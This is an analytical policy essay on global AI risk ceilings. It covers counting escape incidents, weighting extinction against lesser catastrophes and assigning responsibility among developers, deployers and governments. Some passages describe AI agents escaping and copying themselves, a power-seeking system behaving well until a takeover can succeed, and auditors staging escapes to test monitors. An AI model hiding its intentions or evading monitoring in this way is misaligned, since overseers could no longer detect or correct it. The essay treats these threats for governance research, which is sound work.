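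Governments can reduce the risk from escapes without knowing the exact chance that an escape leads to catastrophe. As long as that chance stays the same, halving the number of escapes halves the risk from them. This fails if developers prevent only the harmless escapes, which is another reason to grade them. Researchers can also study the intermediate steps. Suppose one escape in ten goes unnoticed for a week, and one in twenty of those agents copies itself to outside computers. If a catastrophe requires both steps, no more than one escape in 200 can lead to one. That is a loose upper bound, but tests of further steps, such as whether the copies can resist removal, would tighten it.

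A limit on the number of incidents also gives companies a reason not to find them. A careless developer that reports no escapes may appear safer than a competitor that monitors its systems closely and reports ten. A precursor limit could therefore be worse than no limit, because companies would stop collecting information that they now gather for their own purposes.

The remedy is to penalise concealment much more heavily than an incident. Companies could face heavy penalties for failing to report, but only an investigation and compulsory repairs after an incident they reported promptly. Regulators should also have their own access to the evidence. NRC staff analyse incidents themselves, and Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found that government agencies inspect companies repeatedly in the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries, whereas AI companies have mostly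 governed themselves. Auditors could also stage escapes without warning to measure how many a company misses. If its monitors noticed 15 out of 20 staged escapes, six reports of genuine escapes would suggest that about eight had happened.

Gradual disempowerment is the hardest case, because people could lose influence over governments and economies without any incident to report. Drafters can create some events to count, such as a ministry failing to get through a trial month without its AI systems. A treaty could also ban some steps, such as giving an AI system irrevocable authority over soldiers. Neither measure would cover a case where people keep all their formal powers but rely on AI systems to tell them how to use those powers.

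A sudden takeover might come without any warning events. A capable system that was seeking power would have good reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed, so its first escape could end in a takeover. Years without an incident might mean that systems were safe, or that they had become better at hiding their intentions. Limits on warning events should therefore supplement the ceilings on extinction and disempowerment, and a low incident count should not be enough to show that the risks are below those ceilings.

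## How much more a worse outcome should count

Separate ceilings do not settle what governments should do when a measure lowers one risk and raises another, as a single agency in control of all advanced AI might. To compare the two effects, they could multiply the probability of each tier by a weight for its severity and add up the results:

W = Σ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of tier i and wᵢ is its weight. The risk budget would then be one ceiling on W.

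The tiers must not overlap, or the index would count extinction twice. Each possible future therefore belongs only in the worst tier it reaches.

The simplest way to weight an outcome is by the number of living people it would kill. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median forecasts were a 12% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction by then. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 9% for catastrophes short of extinction. These could kill anything from a tenth of humanity to nearly everyone, so the table uses two death tolls.

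| Tier | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 3% | 8 billion | 240 million |
| Lesser catastrophe, if it kills a tenth of humanity | 9% | 800 million | 72 million |
| Lesser catastrophe, if it kills half of humanity | 9% | 4 billion | 360 million |

Extinction contributes more than three times as much as the lesser catastrophe in the first case, but only two-thirds as much in the second. Governments that counted only living people would therefore need to know how deadly the lesser catastrophes were before deciding which tier mattered more.

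Subtracting one median from another is good enough only for an illustration. Suppose three experts put catastrophe at 4%, 12% and 20%, and extinction at 3%, 1% and 10%. The medians, 12% and 3%, differ by 9 points, but the differences between each expert's two forecasts are 1, 11 and 10 points, with a median of 10. A real index would need forecasts of tiers that do not overlap.

A permanent seizure of power that killed nobody would add zero to this index, even if it were certain to happen. A count of deaths also omits suffering and everyone who might have lived later.

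Ratings on a short scale would not solve the problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). If a treaty used such ratings as weights, a 1% chance of a catastrophe would count the same as a 5% chance of negligible harm. Money is a better scale but still a poor one. Rendall reports that in 2004 the American judge Richard Posner put the cost of extinction "very conservatively" at $600 trillion. Bostrom and Cirkovic gave $10 trillion of damage and 10 million deaths as examples of a global catastrophe. By Posner's figure, extinction would be 60 times as bad as the first example, but it would kill 800 times as many people as the second.

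### Parfit's two gaps

Sienicki and Sienicki treat a catastrophe's immediate severity and its effect on humanity's future as different questions. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) had shown in *Reasons and Persons* how far apart the answers can be. He compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of people.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

With today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would cause about 7.9 billion deaths, and a war that killed everyone would cause only 80 million more. Parfit thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If this possible history were a day, civilisation so far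 would take up a fraction of a second.

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians want the greatest sum of happiness, and nearly all the happiness people could ever enjoy lies in the future. Others care little about that sum but value science, art and progress towards a just world, and they can expect the greatest achievements to come later.

Turning the utilitarian version into a weight requires an estimate of how many people could live in the future. Bostrom's conservative figure, cited by Schubert and colleagues, is at least 10¹⁶ lives. With that figure, extinction counts more than a million times as much as the deaths of the 8 billion people now alive. If survivors of a lesser catastrophe would eventually recover, the index would in effect limit only extinction risk, because removing the entire 9% risk of losing half of humanity would count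 no more than lowering the probability of extinction by one in 28 million.

Some estimates are far higher than 10¹⁶. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) mentions calculations of at least 10⁵⁸ people, most of them digital, if humanity spread through the universe. Treaty drafters could not defend any particular number when serious writers' estimates differ by a factor of 10⁴².

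Much lower figures are also possible. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that such calculations often ignore the dangers humanity would still face after surviving this one. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10% in every later century, humanity could expect only about nine more centuries after this one. With 10 billion births in each, that is 90 billion future people, and extinction would weigh about 12 times as much as the deaths of everyone alive. Ord, however, expects the danger to pass. In a passage quoted in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023), he calls the present level of risk "unsustainable" and argues that this period will probably last no more than a few centuries, one way or another. A weight in the millions therefore depends on a forecast that humanity will become much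 safer.

In an abstract published by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton points out another problem with adding up happiness. A dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia, for instance if it had far more people, so a utilitarian would have to regard losing the dystopia as worse. Anyone who finds that absurd needs to weight outcomes by how good the future would be as well as how large.

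### Does anyone lose a future they never have?

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist do not miss anything, so on these views the loss of future generations does not make extinction worse. Torres illustrates the disagreement with Parfit by graphing badness against the percentage of people killed. On person-affecting views, the line rises with the death toll and stops at 100%, while for Parfit it jumps at 100% because extinction also prevents future generations from existing.

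Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four objections to extinction: it prevents millions of people from being born, it ends rational life and civilisation, it causes living people pain or death, and it traumatises them. She accepts only the last two. On this view, a war that killed everyone would count for only about 1% more than a war that killed 99%, apart from any difference in trauma. If everyone freely chose to have no children, the extinction might count for nothing.

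Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in these moral theories rules out claims by possible people. They borrow a later argument of Parfit's, that coming into existence can be good for someone even though it is not *better* for them than never existing. They add that such claims need not be equivalent to those of living people. But if the claims simply add up, even a steep discount would not keep their total weight moderate. With 10¹⁶ possible people, claims each worth a millionth of a living person's would together equal the claims of 10 billion living people, more than the present population.

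Many people hold a view between these positions, known as the procreation asymmetry. It is bad to create a miserable person, but creating a happy one makes the world neither better nor worse. This seems to favour extinction, since some future people will be miserable and the happiness of the rest will not count in the world's favour. Mogensen argues that this does not follow, because adding something neutral to something bad need not give a bad total. A simplified version of one of his examples has three outcomes:

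| Outcome | Afryea's welfare | Beom-seok's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | Never exists |
| Second | 5 | 1 |
| Third | 4 | 4 |

The second outcome is not worse than the first, because it only adds a life worth living. The third is better than the second, because total welfare is higher and the two people share it equally. The third therefore cannot be worse than the first, so adding Beom-seok, whose existence is supposed to be neutral, can cancel out Afryea's loss of a unit of welfare.

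Mogensen shows that it can cancel out a gain in the same way, so people who accept the asymmetry also have trouble saying that humanity's survival would be better than extinction. Their view implies no definite weight for the future. An index needs a number, so in practice they would have to use the deaths of living people instead.

### If suffering matters most

Negative utilitarians want the least possible suffering and think no amount of happiness can outweigh it. The standard objection is that they would have to approve of a weapon that killed everyone painlessly, because everyone alive will suffer at some point. Mogensen notes that this argument overlooks other animals. Human extinction would end human suffering but might not minimise suffering overall.

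A less extreme view is that no amount of well-being can make up for a life of suffering beyond a certain level, as Southan puts it in *Summary*, an outline of another paper by Mogensen. Mogensen thinks the view's greatest drawback is that it seems to support extinction. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* disputes that criticism.

A suffering-focused index would give its highest weight to a future in which enormous numbers of people or other beings suffer terribly for a very long time. Extinction could have a low weight, or a negative one if the index's supporters expected the future to be bad enough. A treaty should not use a negative weight, because governments could then move closer to compliance by raising the probability that everyone dies.

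Torres finds nearly universal agreement that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it made people suffer or die early against their will, and most advocates of extinction accept this too. A treaty can therefore count 8 billion deaths as a reasonable minimum without taking a side on future generations. Parfit's argument is about how much to add to that minimum for the loss of those generations.

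### How people judge the two gaps

In 2019, Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. They lowered his death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible, and did not specify the cause. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the gap was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

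In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question. The control group saw the basic version. One group read about zebras dying, another about people becoming sterile instead of dying, and a third about the basic catastrophes with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. The last group read that humanity, if it survived, would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran the first and last versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share who found the second gap greater.

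| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people think of the immediate victims and overlook the long term. The results support this fairly well, although the effect of sterilisation was not statistically significant in the American group. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to judge the second gap to be greater.

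For the last row, participants had to assume a perfect future. Americans in a separate study by the same researchers expected the future to be about as good as the present, so the last row shouldn't be treated as the public's considered opinion.

The experiments show that many people would add something for the lost future, but they reveal little about how much. If the 80% catastrophe has a badness of C and extinction a badness of E, the second gap (E − C) is greater than the first (C) when E > 2C. Counting deaths alone gives E = 1.25C. Someone who thinks extinction is three times as bad as the lesser catastrophe and someone who thinks it is a million times as bad would both judge the second gap greater.

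People may not set priorities by multiplying weights and probabilities. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million. This lowered their median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave preventing extinction no higher priority relative to healthcare, education and other issues. In another experiment, a short course on multiplying the probability of a harm by its size did not change priorities either. A government that set policy by a weighted index could not count on voters to accept the results, even after explaining the arithmetic.

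### Weighing a loss of power

Permanent disempowerment is harder to weigh than extinction because how bad it is depends on who or what rules. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a human ruler would be worse than an AI. He argues that evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, while developers try to train AI systems to be helpful and honest and can monitor them closely. A person willing to seize control of the world is also probably much less moral than average, and may be vengeful or sadistic.

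Davidson also gives reasons to expect an AI takeover to be worse than a human one. If an AI system seized power, its training would have at least partly failed, and its values could be much stranger than any human's. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity, so they might devote the future to something that people find worthless. A human dictator with no rivals left might have less reason to be cruel. It is hard to say which reasons are stronger, because Davidson extrapolates partly from the good behaviour of systems that could not have taken over.

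A single weight would have to be an average over all these rulers. Suppose extinction has a weight of 1, and half of takeovers leave people comfortable (weight 0.1), 40% leave them poor and oppressed (0.5), and 10% leave them in lasting torment (3). The average weight is then 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.55. More than half of it comes from the rarest case, which forecasters know least about. Governments would also have an interest in the figures, because each could claim that rule by its own leaders would be mild.

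A separate ceiling on the risk of disempowerment seems better than weighing it against extinction, because nobody then has to decide how many deaths a loss of freedom is worth. Drafters could also avoid that decision by giving every permanent takeover the same weight as extinction, on the ground that people could never correct a bad one. But a measure that replaced a 1% risk of extinction with a 1% risk of comfortable rule by AI would then not count as an improvement, although most people would much rather live under such rule than die.

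### Paying for one disaster with another

A single ceiling on W would allow the trade-offs that separate ceilings prevent. In the example with present lives, expected deaths total 600 million if the lesser catastrophe kills half of humanity. Halving the risk of that catastrophe would reduce expected deaths by 180 million. Governments could then let extinction risk rise from 3% to 5.25% without exceeding the original total.

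Giving extinction a heavier weight only reverses the problem. If extinction counts as the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, governments could let the risk of losing half of humanity rise from 9% to 90% in return for cutting extinction risk by about one in three million. Climate policy has a milder version of this problem because methane's weight depends on the period chosen. A tonne of methane counts as about 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years but only about 30 over 100 years.

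Supporters of the index could say that weights exist to allow such exchanges, and a fair exchange does leave the world no worse off if the weights and the probabilities are both right. But governments can check a fall in the number of smaller disasters much more easily than a rise in the risk of extinction. Under a single ceiling, they could use visible improvements to offset a danger that nobody can measure, and whoever had the lowest estimate of extinction risk would find the exchange most attractive.

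### Strict priority, ceilings and capped weights

Under strict priority, no amount of smaller benefits can justify a higher risk of extinction. Bartha and DesRoches (2021), in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, propose a rule of this kind for severe environmental harms. A decision-maker following it chooses whichever of two options has the lower probability of catastrophe, and considers ordinary costs and benefits only if the probabilities are equal. Bartha and DesRoches defend the rule partly on the practical ground that people may have to act before they can put reliable numbers on a catastrophe.

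Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, objects that the rule gives enormous importance to tiny differences at the threshold. He imagines a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during an epidemic. Its advisers agree that the number of extra intensive-care patients will stay just below the catastrophic level without a lockdown, so the economic benefit of staying open can outweigh the harm. Then an unreliable expert predicts one more patient, enough to reach that level. If there is any chance that the expert is right, no economic benefit can justify staying open. Making the threshold vague does not solve this, he argues, because the rule can then recommend A over B, B over C and C over A, or forbid every option.

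The objection would be decisive against strict priority for a tier that starts at 10 million deaths. It is weaker against strict priority for extinction, since Stefánsson grants that extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction. But strict priority for extinction would mean that the lesser tiers almost never mattered, because two policies will almost never have exactly the same estimated risk of extinction. If forecasters estimated that risk at 0.50% for one policy and 0.51% for another, governments would have to choose the first even if it caused a billion more deaths. The difference between those estimates is far smaller than the forecasters' error.

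As a compromise, drafters could give the lost future some weight but cap it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, has such a cap because it scores the severity of loss-of-control scenarios from 0 to 100. A less arbitrary cap for a treaty would limit the future people counted to those expected to be born in the next hundred years. At current birth rates that is about 13 billion. Added to the 8 billion people now alive, they would make extinction count as 21 billion lives lost, or 2.6 times the deaths of everyone now alive. Parfit would consider this far too low and Finneron-Burns too high, but both could see how the drafters arrived at it.

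The table applies each method to two imaginary policies. Policy A brings extinction risk to 3.1% and the risk of losing half of humanity to 1%. Policy B brings them to 2.9% and 9%.

| Method | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present lives only | 288 million | 592 million | A |
| Extinction capped at 21 billion lives | 691 million | 969 million | A |
| Extinction weighted at 10¹⁶ lives | 310 trillion | 290 trillion | B |
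| Strict priority for extinction | 3.1% | 2.9% | B |
| Ceilings of 3% on extinction and 5% on the lesser catastrophe | Breaks the first | Breaks the second | Neither |

Policy A is better than Policy B because it nearly removes a large risk to billions of people, and forecasters could not reliably detect a difference of 0.2 points in extinction risk. But both policies are terrible, and only the separate ceilings rule out both. An index can rank the options without showing that all of them are unacceptable.

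Ceilings have the opposite weakness, since they do not rank policies that all comply or all fail. Governments should therefore use the ceilings to decide which policies are acceptable and a capped index to choose among them. If no available policy is acceptable, governments can use the index to choose one to adopt while they look for something better. Governments should also publish the ranking under several different weights. If the same policy ranks first under all of them, the choice does not depend on anyone's theory of future generations. Otherwise, voters can see which moral assumption changes the result.

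## Which companies and states each definition makes responsible

Governments can meet a global limit on AI risk only if somebody changes their behaviour. The main causes of extinction may differ from the main causes of smaller disasters, so the treaty's definition of catastrophe determines which companies and countries have to change most, even if it names none of them.

### An invented example with three pathways

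All the figures in this example are invented. AI can cause a mass-casualty event in three ways during the budget period, and at most one such event happens.

- **Loss of control:** an AI system acts against the wishes of its developer, who cannot stop it.
- **Misuse of open-weight models:** an attacker uses a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The publisher cannot cut the attacker off or recall the model.
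- **Cascading failures:** an error in one deployed system sets off errors in others, for example when hospitals, power grids and delivery firms all react to the same false signal.

| Pathway | Chance of a mass-casualty event | Share of those events that end in extinction | Chance of extinction | Share of mass-casualty risk | Share of extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 69% |
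| Misuse of open-weight models | 4% | 1% | 0.04% | 40% | 28% |
| Cascading failures | 5% | 0.1% | 0.005% | 50% | 3% |
| Total | 10% | | 0.145% | 100% | 100% |

Loss of control makes up a tenth of the mass-casualty risk but more than two-thirds of the extinction risk, so halving the risk of it would cut the mass-casualty risk by only 5% but the extinction risk by about a third. Halving the risk of cascading failures would cut the mass-casualty risk by a quarter and the extinction risk by less than 2%.

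If the parties set a 0.1% ceiling on the risk of extinction, they could meet it by cutting the risk of loss of control by 45%. Without that cut, they would have to eliminate both of the other pathways, which no government could do. If they set a 5% ceiling on the risk of mass-casualty events, eliminating loss of control would still leave the risk at 9%, so most of the work would fall to those responsible for the other pathways.

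These results depend heavily on the figures forecasters know least about. If 1% of loss-of-control events ended in extinction, instead of 10%, loss of control would account for 18% of the extinction risk and misuse of open-weight models for 73%. Forecasters who disagree about whether anyone would survive an AI takeover could therefore assign most of the responsibility to different groups of companies.

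### From pathways to actors

| Pathway | Who could reduce the risk directly | Which governments have power over them |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The few companies that train frontier models | The states that host those companies, mainly the United States and China |
| Misuse of open-weight models | Publishers, websites that host modified copies, and the malicious users themselves | The states that host publishers, and any state where an attacker might work |
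| Cascading failures | Banks, hospitals, utilities and armed forces that deploy AI systems | Nearly every state, through its regulators and defence ministry |

The event that a limit covers also affects how many governments have to take part. Two governments could make a good start on an extinction limit if most of the risk comes from loss of control. A mass-casualty limit would need regulators in almost every country that uses AI to run hospitals or power grids.

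The example leaves out seizures of power that kill nobody. A limit on permanent disempowerment would also apply to leaders who command armies and police, and to company insiders who could use AI systems for their own ends. Governments would then be limiting something they are among the most likely to do, which may make this definition the hardest to negotiate.

The pathways also overlap, because one company might train a frontier model, publish another with open weights and sell a third to hospitals. That company would contribute to all three rows, so the 10% for loss of control doesn't measure the frontier developers' share of the blame.

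### Accident, misuse and structure

Analysts often divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. The natural remedy for misuse is to change a malicious person's motives or access, and for an accident it is a more careful or competent engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural perspective, which examines how technology and competition shape people's choices. It is most useful when changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same.

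One example is a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared it would be oversensitive and make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

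A loss of control could have a similar history. If an engineer skips a safety test because a rival company is about to release a better model, an investigator could blame the engineer, the managers who set the deadline, or the governments that let the race continue. A treaty can slow the race for everyone, though it can do little about one engineer's carelessness.

The structural perspective also covers militaries that never lose control of an AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a state that uses AI to track an enemy's nuclear missiles and submarines. The enemy fears losing its ability to retaliate, so it has a reason to strike first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI system. A panel could rule that AI contributed materially to the deaths because it made the war more likely, or that AI did not contribute materially because no AI system took part. Drafters should explicitly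 include such wars where records show that fear of an AI capability influenced the decision to attack. Otherwise, military planners could create much of the risk without using any of the budget.

But structural explanations can excuse people too easily. In a discussion of the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the researcher Rohin Shah says that "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation did wrong. He notes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Another commenter describes a category between accident and misuse, for disasters that nobody intended but that result from negligence. A treaty needs this category so that a company that ignores an obvious danger is held responsible, even if it was under competitive pressure.

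### Sorting harms by who is accountable

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies society-wide harms with a series of questions about the people who created the AI technology. A "no" determines the type of risk, and a "yes" leads to the next question.

| Question about the creators | Type of risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
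| Did they expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Wilful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation |

If the answer to every question is yes, the harm is state weaponisation.

Critch and Russell illustrate diffusion of responsibility with the 2010 "flash crash". No single company caused the crash, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage.

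They also imagine how diffuse responsibility could lead to extinction. Their "production web" closely resembles the automated economy Critch and Krueger describe. Companies automate because the ones that keep human staff cannot compete. By the time people understand the danger, they depend on the automated firms for basic needs and cannot agree on when or how to shut them down.

The production web is much slower than a cascading failure, but in both cases nobody in particular is accountable. In the invented example, only one cascading failure in a thousand would end in extinction. If diffuse failures of every kind had a 5% chance of causing mass casualties, and 2% of those events ended in extinction, they would add 0.1 percentage points to the extinction risk, as much as loss of control. A limit on extinction risk therefore makes frontier developers responsible only if diffuse failures rarely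 kill everyone.

Misuse of open-weight models is hard to classify under this scheme, because the questions are about a model's creators and the harm comes from a user. If terrorists download a model and use it to make a pathogen, the publisher did not intend the harm, so the case counts as wilful indifference if the publisher expected a substantial risk and as "worse than expected" if it did not. (If the terrorists altered the model heavily, they might count as its creators.) A company that tested its model, found a danger and released the model anyway would look worse than a company that never ran the tests. Treaty drafters can avoid rewarding ignorance by basing the classification on what a competent publisher would have expected.

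In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) applied a simpler classification on a much larger scale. They collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorted those described in enough detail by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. They attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. The rest were ambiguous or arose from interaction between the two.

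The percentages count entries in lists and should not be read as a division of blame. The repository does not record likelihood or severity, so an entry about offensive chatbot replies counts the same as one about a pandemic. Where a list gives "AI" as the cause, drafters still have to find out who trained the system, who released it and who was running it, because an AI system cannot sign a treaty or pay a fine.

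About 62% of the risks arise after deployment and only 13% before it. If drafters therefore covered only deployed systems, they would leave out an AI agent that escapes during a company's internal tests. Frontier developers are almost solely responsible for that kind of event.

### When several people cause the same harm

A treaty that covers several kinds of actor needs a way to connect each of them to the harm. In another invented case, a company publishes an open-weight model, a hobbyist releases a version without its safeguards, and a cloud firm rents out computers without checking its customers. An attacker uses the modified model and the rented computers to make a nerve agent that kills 1,200 people. Investigators conclude that the attack would have failed if any one of the four had acted differently.

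Under the but-for test, each of the four parties caused all 1,200 deaths, so their shares add up to 4,800, four times the number of people who died. This is consistent with the test, because several parties can each be necessary for the same event, but a budget cannot use these figures as shares of a global total. Also, under the test, no developer is responsible if three rival models would each have been enough for the attack.

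The material-contribution test can count a model that helped even if another model could have replaced it. It would probably cover all four parties in the nerve-agent case, and perhaps a shop that sold the attacker ordinary chemicals. It is a reasonable way to decide who was involved, but it does not measure how much each party contributed.

Added risk can be measured, at least in principle, before anything happens. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty attack depends on whether a powerful open-weight model and a tool for removing safeguards are available:

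| Available to attackers | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| The model only | 0.5% |
| The tool only, for use on older models | 1% |
| Both | 4% |

Withdrawing the model would lower the risk from 4% to 1%, so its added risk is 3 points. Withdrawing the tool instead would lower it from 4% to 0.5%, so the tool's added risk is 3.5 points. These add up to 6.5 points, although the total risk is only 4%. The sum is 2.5 points too high because the model and the tool are much more dangerous together than apart, and the calculation counts the combined danger under both.

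The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the total without counting anything twice. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order of arrival. The model adds 0.5 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, for an average of 1.75. The tool adds 1 point or 3.5, for an average of 2.25. The two shares add up to the total of 4. For three interchangeable models, the rule assigns each a third of the risk instead of zero.

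This way of dividing responsibility would be hard to use in a real treaty. Ten contributors can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and somebody would have to estimate the risk of each combination. The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor, so a company could often reduce its own share by persuading the panel to add the cloud firm and the chemical supplier.

Drafters don't need exact shares for most purposes. They need only the total risk, which is 4% here, to check whether the world is within the ceiling. They can choose between measures by comparing how much each would lower that total, as long as they don't add the reductions together. They can also give each kind of actor duties that suit its role, such as testing models before publication or checking the identity of cloud customers.

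### How exclusions change the blame

California's SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. In the three-pathway example, suppose that half of the misuse risk involves such information, and that 2 of the 5 percentage points for cascading failures come from armed forces acting lawfully. If a treaty excluded both, the reported mass-casualty risk would fall from 10% to 6%, but the actual risk would not change. Loss of control's share of the reported risk would rise from 10% to 17%, so frontier developers would appear responsible for more of the risk without having changed what they do.

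If the exclusion for public information applies, only the attacker is responsible, and the attacker is not a party to the treaty. That may be the right result when a model only repeats a public recipe, but not when it also corrects the attacker's mistakes.

The government exclusion probably also frees the company that supplied the model from responsibility, since the act excludes risks from the activity itself. The exclusion names only the federal government, so a foreign army's use of an American model could count as a catastrophic risk where the same use by the US army would not. China would be unlikely to accept that in a treaty, but if every government had the same exemption, each could exempt its own military use of AI by passing laws that made it lawful.

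The act's definitions leave out other actors. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk has to come from a "frontier developer's" development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. The definition therefore does not separately cover the conduct of a bank or hospital that runs the model badly. It is also unclear whether a company that modifies a downloaded frontier model becomes a frontier developer, because the act counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training towards its computing threshold. These gaps are tolerable in a law about developers' disclosures, but in the three-pathway example deployers are the most direct cause of half the mass-casualty risk.

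### Who gains from which definition

Companies and governments often favour definitions that place the burden on others. This does not prove that they chose a definition out of self-interest, and a self-interested argument can still be right. It helps to separate what they have said from the motives their interests might suggest.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the clearest link between an event and a set of duties. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conclude that humanity could probably survive misuse, war, economic disruption and extreme concentrations of power. They see a greater and more irreversible danger in AI systems capable of permanently disempowering humanity, which they think would plausibly lead to extinction.

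The treaty's duties follow from this ranking. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 advanced AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, but people could still use existing AI systems. The United States and China would lead the coalition. The burden would therefore fall mainly on developers, chip owners, researchers and these two governments, with very little on hospitals or banks.

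Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also reduce misuse and instability, so people with other worries might support it. A halt would reduce misuse of future models, but it cannot recall open-weight models that attackers have already downloaded. A government mainly worried about mass casualties would therefore need other measures as well. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would have drawbacks for their own country, including the loss of America's lead in AI, so they probably did not choose their event for national advantage.

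### The dispute over the word "extinction"

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 warns of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and human rights violations, and says meaningful human control will become harder to exert. It does not mention extinction. One reader of the organisers' announcement, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, approved of the red lines but was disappointed by the omission.

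Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a lead organiser who heads the French Center for AI Safety, replied that the organisers had hesitated over the word and deliberately left it out because it "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing". He argued that loss of meaningful human control was more concrete for policymakers and would come before most of the worst scenarios, including extinction. Another commenter preferred to talk about disempowerment, saying that extinction is a more speculative later step and makes people think of science fiction.

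This stated reason is direct evidence of the organisers' motive, but weaker evidence about the signatories, because Segerie was predicting what they would have done. Hundreds of prominent people also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, though it asked for much less than an enforced international agreement.

Changing the term from "extinction" to "human control" also changed who is held responsible for the risk. People who worry about extinction usually look first at the companies building the most capable systems. "Human control" also covers armies that let machines choose whom to kill. In Segerie's account of a UN Security Council debate that month, China called for keeping AI under human control and preventing weapons that operate without human intervention, and France said no autonomous weapon should make life-or-death decisions without human control. The call's list of possible red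 lines also includes mass surveillance, for which governments are often responsible.

### Chinese open-weight models

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees say the risks are growing as the models become more capable, and that ordinary tests may miss differences in the models' behaviour and security. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor have used such models for work such as customer assistance and coding.

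The committees state national security as their concern and do not propose a global definition of catastrophe, but the definition would affect how much responsibility Chinese publishers bear. In the three-pathway example, misuse of open-weight models accounts for 40% of the mass-casualty risk and 28% of the extinction risk. The United States would therefore have an interest in a mass-casualty limit if Chinese companies published most of the dangerous models, while China would have an interest in an extinction limit because it would put more pressure on the leading American developers. This reasoning does not show what either government actually wants.

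The report itself infers a motive when it calls the release of open-weight models a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, citing state policy and funding as support. But it finds that American companies choose these models for their low cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, which would explain their spread whether or not Beijing had planned it. An observer could equally suspect the committees of protecting American industry, since they recommend building an American alternative. That motive would be just as hard to prove and, even if true, would not reduce the security risks.

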